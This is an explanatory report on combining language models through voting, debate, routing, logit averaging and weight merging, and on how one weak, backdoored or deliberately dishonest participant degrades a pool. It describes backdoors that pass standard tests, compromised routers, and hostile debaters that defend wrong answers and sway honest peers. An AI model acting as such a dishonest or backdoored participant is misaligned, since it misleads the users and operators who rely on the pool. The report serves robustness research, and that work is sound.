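# Debate, routing and merging of language models, and what one untrustworthy participant does to each

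## Four ways to pool language models, and what makes a participant untrustworthy

Pooling means combining several large language models to produce one result. The models form a pool, and each one is a participant. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, using billions of stored numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Developers can pool models by passing finished text from one to another, choosing one model for each question, adding up their logits, or blending their weights.

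People pool models because no single one is best at everything. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that any one model underrepresents some data (rare dialects, recent events, private documents), some skills and some groups of people, and that further training to fix one gap can damage other abilities. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts 26 pooling methods into one software library and tests them on two pools of three models each. Pooling beat the models working alone in 61.0% of the combinations of model pool and task. None of the models in those runs was malicious, and the paper lists the effect of malicious models among its open questions.

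### What the models exchange

Researchers usually sort methods for pooling language models by how much access to each model a method needs. Feng, Ding and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2025, and MoCo also uses it.

Pools that exchange text require little of their participants, which can have entirely different architectures and can be closed models that a vendor offers only as an online service. In multi-agent debate, each model answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and revises its own over a few rounds, after which a vote or a summarising model determines the result. In a Mixture-of-Agents, layers of models pass drafts forward to one last model, the aggregator, which writes the final answer. Feng and colleagues identify a weakness in exchanging text, which is that errors spread because one model's output is another's input.

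A router reads the question and picks one whole model to answer it, as a hospital receptionist sends each patient to one department. Again the models need share nothing. A close relative, the cascade, tries a cheap model first and passes the question on only if the answer looks doubtful. With plain routing, the other participants never see the question, and so none of them can contradict a bad answer. (A mixture-of-experts does something similar inside one network, where a gate sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.)

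Software can also pool models at each step of text generation. It averages the scores that all participants give to each possible next token, then uses the averages to choose one token. The participants must share a vocabulary so that their scores refer to the same tokens.

How much a bad participant can affect the result depends on whether the software averages probabilities or logits. The MoCo paper describes an average of probabilities. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which uses MoCo's software, describes an average of logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. Suppose five sound participants in a pool of six give the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, while a bad participant gives the right token a probability of one in a million and the wrong one nearly all the rest. Averaging the probabilities leaves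 the right token at 75%. Averaging the logits leaves it at about 38%, so the wrong token becomes the more likely one. One participant in six can move an average of probabilities by at most a sixth, but that limit doesn't apply when the software averages logits.

A variant contrasts the scores. It ranks the participants on a practice test, takes the logits of the best one and pushes them away from those of the worst:

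L = L_best + λ(L_best − L_worst)

λ sets the strength of the push. A weak participant is useful in this scheme as an example of what to avoid. A participant that does well on the practice test but misbehaves elsewhere is more worrying, because it may become L_best.

Finally, merging combines the weights of several models into a single model, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across all of them. The models generally need the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart, and in practice merging works best when they all descend from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call that common starting point the most important factor. The units inside a network have no natural order, so two networks trained separately may do the same job with different units, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated parts.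 Fine-tuned copies of one base model (copies that have had further training on some speciality) largely keep the order they started with. Many merging methods therefore work with each copy's difference from the base, called its task vector. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models.

### Where pools run in 2026

Several products now query more than one vendor's models for the same request. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced two such features for the company's research assistant. Critique, which uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, has one model draft a report and a second review and improve it. Council runs an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model side by side, and a judge model then summarises where their reports agree and differ. Microsoft offers Council only through Frontier,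 its early-access programme.

OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* has a panel of models, three by default, answer in parallel. An analyst model compares their answers, and the model that received the request uses that comparison to write the final answer. Despite the name, this is closer to a Mixture-of-Agents than to routing, since every panel member answers. The analyst model treats points that all or most of the panel agreed on as more reliable, which should reduce the influence of a lone bad participant. But it also lists insights that only one model offered, so a false claim from a single participant could still enter the final answer. The open-source project vLLM has added the same pattern of panel and judge to its routing software. According to vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026), its version also records which models took part and what happened, which anyone tracing the source of a bad answer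 would need to know.

The evidence that these products work comes mostly from their makers. Microsoft reports that on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The test did not include a deliberately bad participant.

Microsoft also sells routing in the strict sense. It describes the model router in its Foundry service as a trained language model that selects a model for each prompt. According to one version of the documentation, the router can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, and customers can set it to favour quality, cost or a balance of the two. Microsoft's catalogue page, *model-router*, lists more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

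Merged models circulate mainly on public hubs, above all Hugging Face, where anyone can upload weights for others to download. In *Merge Models*, the user suayptalha shares a collection made with MergeKit, a widely used merging toolkit. In *Fused Models*, the user Elsephire shares models made by adding up task vectors. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top ranks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Someone who downloads a merged model gets one set of weights, so they can't query the original participants separately and have only the uploader's description to tell them which models were merged.

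### Weak, corrupted and hostile participants

An untrustworthy participant is one that pushes the pool towards wrong or unsafe results. That covers three rather different situations.

A participant can be honest but weak. It may be small, old, or a medical specialist answering a question about code. Nobody has tampered with it, and an ordinary test on the right subject will usually reveal the weakness.

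A participant can also be corrupt without its owner's knowledge. A company might download a fine-tuned model and add it to a pool without knowing that a stranger had altered the training data. The person who uploaded the model may not have known either.

Somebody may also contribute a model in order to do damage. Yang and colleagues say such a person might want to get round the system's safety rules, spoil its reasoning and factual accuracy, or promote a political agenda. They define a malicious model as one that its makers deliberately engineered or trained to give wrong, misleading or unsafe responses. An experiment can measure only what the model does, and two models with the same behaviour will do a pool the same harm whatever their owners wanted. Intent starts to matter once the owner can react, because a hostile contributor can study the pool's defences and submit a better disguised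 model, whereas a weak model does not adapt to those defences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their malicious models may not represent adversaries who adapt in this way.

A corrupted or hostile model may carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in it and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so it can score as well as any other model on a standard test. Admitting participants by test score is a sensible way to keep out weak models, but it will let in a backdoored model that scores well.

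The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If an experimenter puts the trigger into 200 questions and the model gives the planted response to 180 of them, the rate is 90%. The rate means little unless we also know how often the same response appears without the trigger and how well the model does on normal questions. Researchers also use the term for the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils when there is no trigger. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define success differently.

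### Trouble from outside the participants

Bad results can come from the input even when every participant is sound. A malicious user can write a prompt that leads the models to produce something unsafe, and removing a model from the pool will not fix this. A backdoor requires both a bad participant and an input containing its trigger, which a user may type on purpose or by accident. When models search the web, as those in OpenRouter's panel do, harmful input can also come from the pages they read.

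A compromised router can do harm even when every participant is sound, for example by sending medical questions to the model that is worst at medicine. The router affects every answer, while a participant affects only the answers to questions that reach it. An aggregator or a judge model that writes or selects the final answer also affects every answer, so there is little reason to expect the harm from any of these components to shrink as the pool grows.

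The word "debate" can be confusing because it refers to two different methods. In AI safety research, it often means a method of human oversight in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model and knows less than the debaters. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so that the judge can reach a sound verdict on a question too hard to settle unaided. The method is designed to handle dishonesty by giving each debater an opponent, and in some experiments one debater is assigned the wrong answer to defend. Pools use collaborative debate, which has no assigned sides and often no judge. Each model treats the others' answers as possible help and may adopt them, which a dishonest participant can exploit. Feng and colleagues classify collaborative debate as competition between models, which makes the two methods look more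 alike than they are. A finding that judges see through dishonest debaters would be weak evidence that fellow participants do.

### A yardstick for the harm

Yang and colleagues measure the damage by comparing a pool of sound models with the same pool after a bad model has joined. Their standard pool has five sound models and one bad one. A loss of, say, 10 points is hard to judge on its own, because it would be large if the added model were only slightly weak but small if it were disastrous.

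This report compares the loss caused by one bad participant with that participant's proportional share. In a pool of n equal participants, the proportional share is 1/n of the harm the bad participant does when used alone. For example, a model that alone scores 60 points below its peers has a proportional share of 10 points in a pool of six. A pool that picked one of its six participants at random for every question would also lose 10 points on average. The measure is this report's own, and the studies do not report their results in this form.

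A pool dilutes the harm if it loses less than the proportional share, inherits it if it loses about that much, and amplifies it if it loses more. In the example, the pool would dilute the harm if it lost 2 points, inherit it if it lost 10, and amplify it if it lost 25. If it lost all 60, the five sound participants would contribute nothing. A router can easily produce any of these results. If the bad model is 60 points worse on every kind of question, a router loses nothing if it never picks that model, 10 points if it sends it a sixth of the questions, and 30 if it sends it half.

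The calculation also works for backdoors. If one model in a pool of six has an attack success rate of 90% when used alone, and the other five never show the planted behaviour, its proportional share is 15 percentage points.

The yardstick is rough, and it needs the bad participant's score when used alone, which not every experiment reports. Chance also blurs the boundaries. On a test of 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between a loss of 8 points and a loss of 10 may well be due to chance. The share also shrinks as the pool grows. A bad model whose share is 10 points in a pool of six has a share of only 5 points in a pool of twelve, so a 10-point loss counts as inheritance in the smaller pool but as amplification in the larger one.

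## What voting and debate add to a single model's answer

The classic argument for asking several models instead of one is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each juror is right more often than not and errs independently of the others, a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, notes that majority voting among language models rests on the same theorem. The argument also assumes, less obviously, that each participant reports the answer it worked out and that each vote counts equally.

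### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers and five participants, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

So voting raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. Now replace one of the five with a participant that always votes wrong. The majority is right only if at least three of the other four are right:

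4(0.7³)(0.3) + 0.7⁴ = 0.652

The pool is right 65.2% of the time, less often than a single honest model. When one of seven voters is always wrong, the majority is right 74.4% of the time, so voting still helps, but much less than if all seven were honest.

One vote can do this much damage because small groups often split evenly. The fifth vote matters only when the other four are tied, which happens on 26.5% of questions. An honest fifth participant would break 70% of those ties correctly, while the bad one breaks none correctly, so the pool's accuracy falls by 0.265 × 0.7, or 18.5 points. If the loss were proportional to the bad participant's share of the votes, it would be 14 points, a fifth of the 70-point gap between that participant and its peers.

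| Participants | All honest | One always wrong | Loss (points) | Proportional share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 90.7% | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The vote therefore amplifies the harm in a small pool and begins to dilute it at about fifteen participants. The ratio of loss to share doesn't depend on how bad the participant is. One that guesses at random lowers the accuracy of the pool of five by 5.3 points, against a share of 4. The accuracy of the others strongly affects the ratio. If the honest participants were each right 90% of the time, four of them would tie on only 5% of questions, and a pool of five would lose about 4 points to an always-wrong member whose share is 18.

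### Average accuracy hides the hard questions

A model that is right 70% of the time overall is more likely to be right on some questions than on others. Voting helps on questions where each participant is more likely right than wrong, and hurts on the rest. If five participants each have an independent 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority has a 16% chance of being right.

Suppose that participants are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining quarter. Their average is still 70%, but a vote among five now reaches only 74.6%, and adding more voters can't raise it past 75%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, a committee's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical member is more likely wrong than right as the committee grows.

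Voters can more easily reach the right answer when a question has more than two options, because the wrong votes can split among several answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that participants need not be right more than half the time, as long as they give the right answer more often than any other. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on formal logic questions, it scored 38% alone and 52% by a vote of five copies. Their guarantee for large pools applies only above K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 voters. They analyze the small pools that people use in practice separately.

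### Models that make the same mistakes

The example with the hard quarter of questions also shows what correlated errors look like. When one participant fails there, the others probably fail too. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two participants' errors. In the example ρ is about 0.57, so five votes are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to only about ten independent voters. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy.

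Measured correlations between language models' errors are high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, the two wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% at random. When wrong answers coincide this often, extra answer options give less protection than the theory suggests.

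Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. Accurate models also agreed on more of theirs, even across companies and architectures, which is more worrying for anyone mixing vendors to get independent errors. Some of these shared mistakes may be right answers marked wrong, because test answer keys contain errors. Such cases would account for a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model improves. A question with one very tempting wrong option would also produce matching mistakes, and those do harm a vote.

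*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a panel of nine models label the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The loss was larger still in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Estimates from different models had errors correlated at 0.59, so thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model were typically worth between 1.08 and 1.31, depending on the condition, so mixing models helped only slightly. Unlike Kim and colleagues' study, this one found no clear sign that errors were more correlated between models from the same family than between other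 models.

Changing the prompts seems to improve voting only a little. *Model Capability Dominates* gave each voter a different strategy, such as starting from small cases or working backwards. Prompt changes raised or lowered the score by at most about 2 points. Replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one raised the expected score of an eight-vote majority from 31.0 to 39.3.

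### Honest reports and equal votes

An always-wrong voter violates the assumption that participants report what they compute. The theory of Byzantine agreement studies how many such participants a group can tolerate. Debate makes the assumption somewhat less reliable even when every participant is honest, because a model that has read its peers' answers may repeat one of them instead of giving its own.

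Equal votes make sense only for participants of similar quality. If one participant is right 90% of the time and four others 60%, a majority of the five is right about 79% of the time, even with independent errors, which is worse than using the best participant alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, where a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study attributes the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, and models that failed on a question did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Unequal accuracy may well have contributed too.

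Equal votes also favour whichever family of models has the most members in the pool. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, shows that a large family whose members make nearly the same errors is worth about one vote but casts many. If three participants in a pool of five are near-copies of one model, they outvote the other two whenever they agree, and anyone who corrupts their common ancestor controls the result. The proposed remedy is to hold a vote within each family and then give each family one vote. It works best when families differ in size and each family is right more often than wrong. It also gives a bad model with no relatives in the pool as much weight as a family of good ones.

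A simple majority isn't always the best threshold. A panel that approves computer code may do better to require seven votes out of nine if missing a fault does far more harm than rejecting sound code. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calibrates such thresholds on the votes of 28 models across four tasks. Its method allows models' errors to correlate more strongly on bad cases than on good ones, or the reverse, a difference that a single average correlation would hide.

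### How a debate runs

A vote discards the reasoning behind each answer. Multi-agent debate tries to use it. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the protocol that most later experiments follow, with several copies of one model as participants. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, reused it for groups of three models, in these steps:

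1. Each participant answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. The software shows each participant the others' answers and reasoning, along with its own previous response. It asks the participant to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice and to give an updated answer.
3. All participants revise at the same time, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Wynn and colleagues used two. If the responses are too long, a model summarises them first.
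4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the pool's answer.

One of the questions that Wynn and colleagues used is how many guests would make two party venues cost the same, if one charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food and the other charges $25 per guest with food included. In a hypothetical debate, participant A divides 200 by 25 and answers 8, leaving out the food charge at the first venue. B and C both write 200 + 5n = 25n and answer 10. In the next round, A reads their working, finds the missing $5, and changes its answer to 10. B and C read A's working and keep their answers, so the vote is now unanimous.

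Debate didn't change the result here, since B and C would have won a vote anyway. It would have changed the result if B alone had been right and had persuaded the other two with its equation. But A and C might equally have persuaded B to drop the food. Whether debate beats voting depends on which of these happens more often.

### Why debate may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the participants' first answers with a vote after debate. Their pools had five copies of one small model, and they used seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests) and human preferences. These are the average accuracies, with the debates in the form where every participant reads all the others:

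| Model | Alone | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.693 | 0.676 | 0.724 |

The vote had the best average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, almost the whole gap between the vote and debate comes from the two mathematical tests. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and two-round debate only 76%. On the other five tests, debate matched the vote or beat it by at most 3 points. For Llama, the vote did better on five of the seven tests.

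The pattern held for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 94.3% on school mathematics with voting and 94.0% in its best debate. When the researchers gave the participants different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two-round debate scored slightly higher than voting on medical questions, 84.2% against 82.4%.

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model a participant's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, as if it had already seen that many votes for each. Formally, the counts α are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The participant draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws its answer from that set. Overall, it gives answer k with probability α_k divided by the sum of all the counts. After each round it adds the answers it has just read to its counts:

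α_new = α_old + c

where c records how many participants, itself included, gave each answer.

Suppose five participants choose between two answers, and each starts with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. If four of the five then answer correctly, each participant's counts become 10 and 5, and its belief rises to 0.67. If only two answer correctly, the counts become 8 and 7, and its belief falls to 0.53. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which makes the counts 9 and 6 and leaves the belief at 0.6.

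The same thing happens with any starting numbers. Let S be the sum of a participant's counts, p its belief in the right answer, and n the number of answers it reads. If the participants it reads have an average belief of p, it can expect np of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is then

(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If accuracy in a debate behaves this way, individual debates may move towards the truth or away from it, but these changes cancel out on average. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their five participants stayed nearly flat from round to round.

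The pool's final vote can still get worse, because the theorem concerns only each participant's belief. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Self-Debate* that participants read increasingly similar text each round, so their answers become more correlated and the effective number of votes falls. This would explain why a vote after five rounds did worse than a vote before any debate.

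The result depends on a participant's belief being equal to the average belief of those it reads. This is true of identical models that all read one another. If abilities differ, weaker participants make the stronger ones' answers worse, while stronger participants improve the weaker ones' answers. A dishonest participant would move the group further towards the wrong answer.

Wynn and colleagues tested debate in groups drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, debate raised the score of a group with one of each model from 57.8% to 63.4%, but lowered that of a group with one Llama and two Mistrals from 40.0% to 28.0%. On a test of common sense, debate lowered every group's score, including those of groups of identical models, though some losses were under a point. Many participants switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading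 their peers' responses.

Participants in Choi and colleagues' model of debate only count answers and never judge the reasoning behind them, so the model comes close to assuming its conclusion. Someone who reads two solutions to a mathematical problem can often tell which is sound, however many people support each. Their theorem is best read as describing debate among participants who can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

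### When debate beats a vote

Debate helps only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues estimated the possible gain by locking a participant's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 0.708 to 0.829. This method needs the answer key, so the result is only an upper limit. They also tried two practical versions. In one, a participant keeps its answer if that answer matches the majority's. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, scoring about 0.763 after two rounds, but neither reached the plain vote's 0.769.

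Liu and colleagues add judgement to the counting model. After reading the others' arguments, a participant also adds counts of its own, which represent its private critique of them. In the example with counts of 6 and 4, suppose the critique adds five more. A critique no better than the participant's existing belief would put three of them on the right answer. If it puts four there instead, expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.65. The gains shrink as counts accumulate, so even a participant with steady good judgement benefits less from each further round.

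They then trained models to have this judgement. They collected a model's solutions to each problem, showed the model one solution that reached its most common answer and one that reached the runner-up, and rewarded it if its final answer was right. For models given ordinary training on the same kind of problems, one round of debate among five copies changed average accuracy on four mathematics tests by between −0.6 and +0.8 points relative to a vote. With debate training, the gain was 1.7 points for the smallest model and 4.9 for the largest, Qwen3-8B, which went from 56.7% by vote to 61.6% after debate. The gain grew with model size, which is encouraging, though all three models were small. On the easiest of the four tests, debate still lowered the middle-sized model's accuracy by about a point.

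Letting participants say how sure they are can also make right answers more persuasive. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take the others' scores into account. They prove that if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and participants give them more weight, expected belief in the right answer rises. A participant that is always confident would undermine the assumption that confident answers are right more often.

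Zhu and colleagues also tried to start debates from a wider range of answers. They sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing them to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. But on the full MMLU test, debates that started from diverse answers still did worse than a plain vote for both models tested. In ordinary debates, the number of different starting answers barely correlated with the gain from debating (0.07 and 0.02). Selecting for unusual answers also makes a lone wrong answer more likely to enter the debate.

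Debate that combined diverse answers with confidence scores beat the vote for both models on all eight question sets, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The comparison somewhat favours debate, because the voting models had not had the extra training. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to choose the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen trained this way scored 35.3%, compared with 36.1% with confidence scores and 33.5% for the vote. Most of the gain on GPQA may therefore come from learning to compare answers.

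A pool can also reserve debate for the questions where it is likely to help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that two seemingly conflicting theories are each correct under their own assumptions. One is the martingale result. The other, by Hu and colleagues (2025), treats debate as a search for a hidden concept behind the question, and predicts that debate can beat a vote if at least one participant starts with an answer that clearly fits the right concept. Participants who are all alike only pass information around, but if one has a clearly better answer, the others can move towards it.

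In one system, a leader model answers alone, and the software checks how much probability the leader gave to the tokens of its final answer. If the probability is low, another model challenges the answer and the leader revises it. Further models join one at a time if the probability stays low. On 500 mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 74.8% in ordinary debate, 86.4% by a vote of seven samples and 87.2% with this method. The method beat voting by four problems, but it used about 1,100 tokens per problem, against 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. Ordinary debate beat voting in one comparison, on the hardest mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% in debate and 84.7% by vote.

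Selective debate makes the pool depend heavily on its leader. When the leader is confident and wrong, no other participant sees the question. In Yoa and colleagues' data, answers in the highest confidence band were right 85.5% of the time, so setting the threshold to skip debate for all of them would leave about one in seven wrong.

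## What one dishonest debater does to the others

In a plain vote, a participant that always answers wrongly adds only one bad vote. In a debate, the others read its answer and reasoning before they answer again, so it can change their votes too. Discarding its vote once someone has identified it doesn't correct the votes of honest participants who have already adopted its answer.

Experimenters can measure this influence separately from the dishonest debater's own vote. If they compare the votes from before and after the discussion, that vote is counted both times, so any change comes from participants who switched. They can also leave it out and count only the honest participants' answers.

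### How fast honest participants drift

Choi and colleagues model debate as a process in which participants add the answers they read to a running tally. In this model, debate among identical honest participants doesn't change their expected belief in the right answer. If even one participant always gives the wrong answer, the others' expected belief in the right answer falls.

Suppose M of the N participants behave like this. An honest participant has counts that add up to S and a belief p in the right answer. It reads N answers, its own included. The M dishonest ones are all wrong, and each of the N − M honest ones is right with probability p, so it can expect to read (N − M)p right answers. Its expected belief after the round is

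(Sp + (N − M)p) / (S + N) = p × (1 − M / (S + N))

In a pool of five with one dishonest participant and a starting S of 5, the first round multiplies belief by 9/10. S is then 10, so the second round multiplies belief by 14/15, and the third multiplies it by 19/20. A belief of 0.70 falls to 0.63, then 0.588, then 0.559. This row and the others in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Pool | Starting S | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
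|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dishonest in five | 5 | 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.588 | 0.559 |
| One dishonest in five | 20 | 0.70 | 0.672 | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| One dishonest in ten | 5 | 0.70 | 0.653 | 0.627 | 0.609 |
| Two dishonest in five | 5 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.485 | 0.437 |

Participants with firmer initial beliefs (a larger S) drift less, as do participants in a larger pool. Belief keeps falling, though more slowly as the debate continues. In the first row, it drops below one half in the seventh round, and it would approach zero in a long enough debate because the honest participants get no new evidence and the dishonest one never changes its position.

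Two rounds of this influence cost a pool about as much as the bad ballot does. In the earlier example of a vote among five, the bad ballot lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 65.2%. If discussion then brings the honest participants down from 70% to 58.8%, the vote is right only about 45% of the time. (This is a rough figure, because it treats their answers as independent.)

The model leaves out arguments, so it is a useful baseline. If honest participants lose more accuracy than it predicts, the dishonest one is probably persuading them with its arguments, and if they lose less, they can probably tell that it is being dishonest.

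### Early experiments

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one dishonest participant into groups of three and gave it a wrong answer to defend. The groups debated general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law for three rounds. The researchers report that group accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%.

Those losses include the effect of the dishonest member's own vote. The change between the first vote and the last shows the effect of persuasion alone. By that measure, groups of GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 percentage points on each of the four tests, and groups of Llama 3 8B lost 12 to 25. Groups of GPT-4o lost about 6 points on two tests and gained 3 and 9 on the other two, and on all four they agreed with the dishonest member less at the end than at the start. The dishonest member appears to have run on the same model as the rest of its group,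 so GPT-4o may be good at resisting falsehoods, bad at arguing for them, or both.

Longer debates didn't help. In debates of up to nine rounds on common misconceptions, participants who had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups (up to six members) scored better overall, but their accuracy fell from round to round by a similar proportion to that of smaller groups. This similarity doesn't fit the counting model, in which a lone dishonest participant has less effect in a larger group, and later experiments contradict the finding.

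### Swapping one member of a panel of three

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when an operator adds a model from another family to a panel without knowing whether it is honest. They started with three copies of one model and replaced one copy with a different model, which was honest in some debates and hostile in others. The hostile version committed to a plausible wrong answer and defended it. Each debate had an initial answer and four revisions. The table gives the accuracy of the original models only.

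| Original models and test | Third member | Before debate | After one revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | Another copy | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| | Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 34.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | Another copy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
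| | Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | Another copy | 41.8% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| | Honest Gemma 2B | 42.5% | 46.1% | 43.7% |
| | Hostile Gemma 2B | 42.2% | 36.2% | 33.2% |

Accuracy barely changed in the panels of identical copies, as the counting model predicts. The model's predictions are also accurate at first for the small Llamas with a hostile member. With S set from the first revision, it predicts 32.6% accuracy after the second, and the actual figure was 32.7%. Their accuracy then stopped falling, whereas the model predicts a fall to 28%. The large Llamas' accuracy fell faster than the model predicts and then also levelled off.

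A hostile member that is always wrong would score about zero by itself, so its proportional share of the harm in a panel of three is a third of the normal accuracy. For the large Llamas, that share is 14 points, but they lost 20, so the panel amplified the harm even without counting the hostile member's vote. The small Llamas lost 7 points, compared with a share of 13, and GPT-4.1 lost less than half a point, compared with a share of 25.

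The paper's main measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of honest participants' answer changes at the first revision that produced a wrong answer. For the large Llamas it was 89% among themselves, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the hostile one. The rate alone understates the hostile newcomer's harm because it leaves out how often the Llamas changed their answers, which rose from 12% among themselves to 44% with the hostile newcomer. As a share of all answers, harmful revisions rose from 11% to 40%. Many of these revisions only replaced one wrong answer with another, so accuracy is the better guide to the damage.

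### An honest newcomer in a contaminated panel

Nilayam and colleagues also studied panels made up of two honest copies of a model and one dishonest copy. They replaced one of the honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b and used a second measure, the flip rate. Among the questions that every honest member answered correctly at first, the flip rate is the share on which at least one honest member was wrong by the end.

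The large Llamas' flip rate was 13.6% in a clean panel of three honest Llamas, 30.8% with the hostile copy, and 6.1% with both the hostile copy and the strong, honest newcomer. So the panel with both additions kept right answers more often than the clean panel did.

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers count. The honest members of the last panel are one Llama and gpt-oss-120b, and a strong model that rarely abandons a right answer lowers the rate just by replacing a Llama. But this can't explain the whole improvement. When the two honest Llamas faced the hostile copy, at least one of them flipped on 30.8% of the questions, so on average each flipped on at least 15.4%. If the remaining Llama had behaved as before on similar questions, the rate would have been at least 15.4% even if gpt-oss-120b never flipped. It was 6.1%, so gpt-oss-120b evidently helped the Llama keep its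 right answers.

It is less clear that the newcomer helped because it came from another family, since it also seems to have been much better at mathematics. After one revision, the honest members of that panel averaged 76%, while Llamas debating only each other never got above 44%. An equally strong model from the Llama family might have protected the panel just as well.

The effect was smaller for GPT-4.1. On hard mathematics, the hostile copy raised the flip rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%, and the honest newcomer lowered the rate to 5.4%. On SciBench, a set of science problems, the rate was 0.4% without the hostile copy, 7.3% with it, and 2.6% with the honest newcomer.

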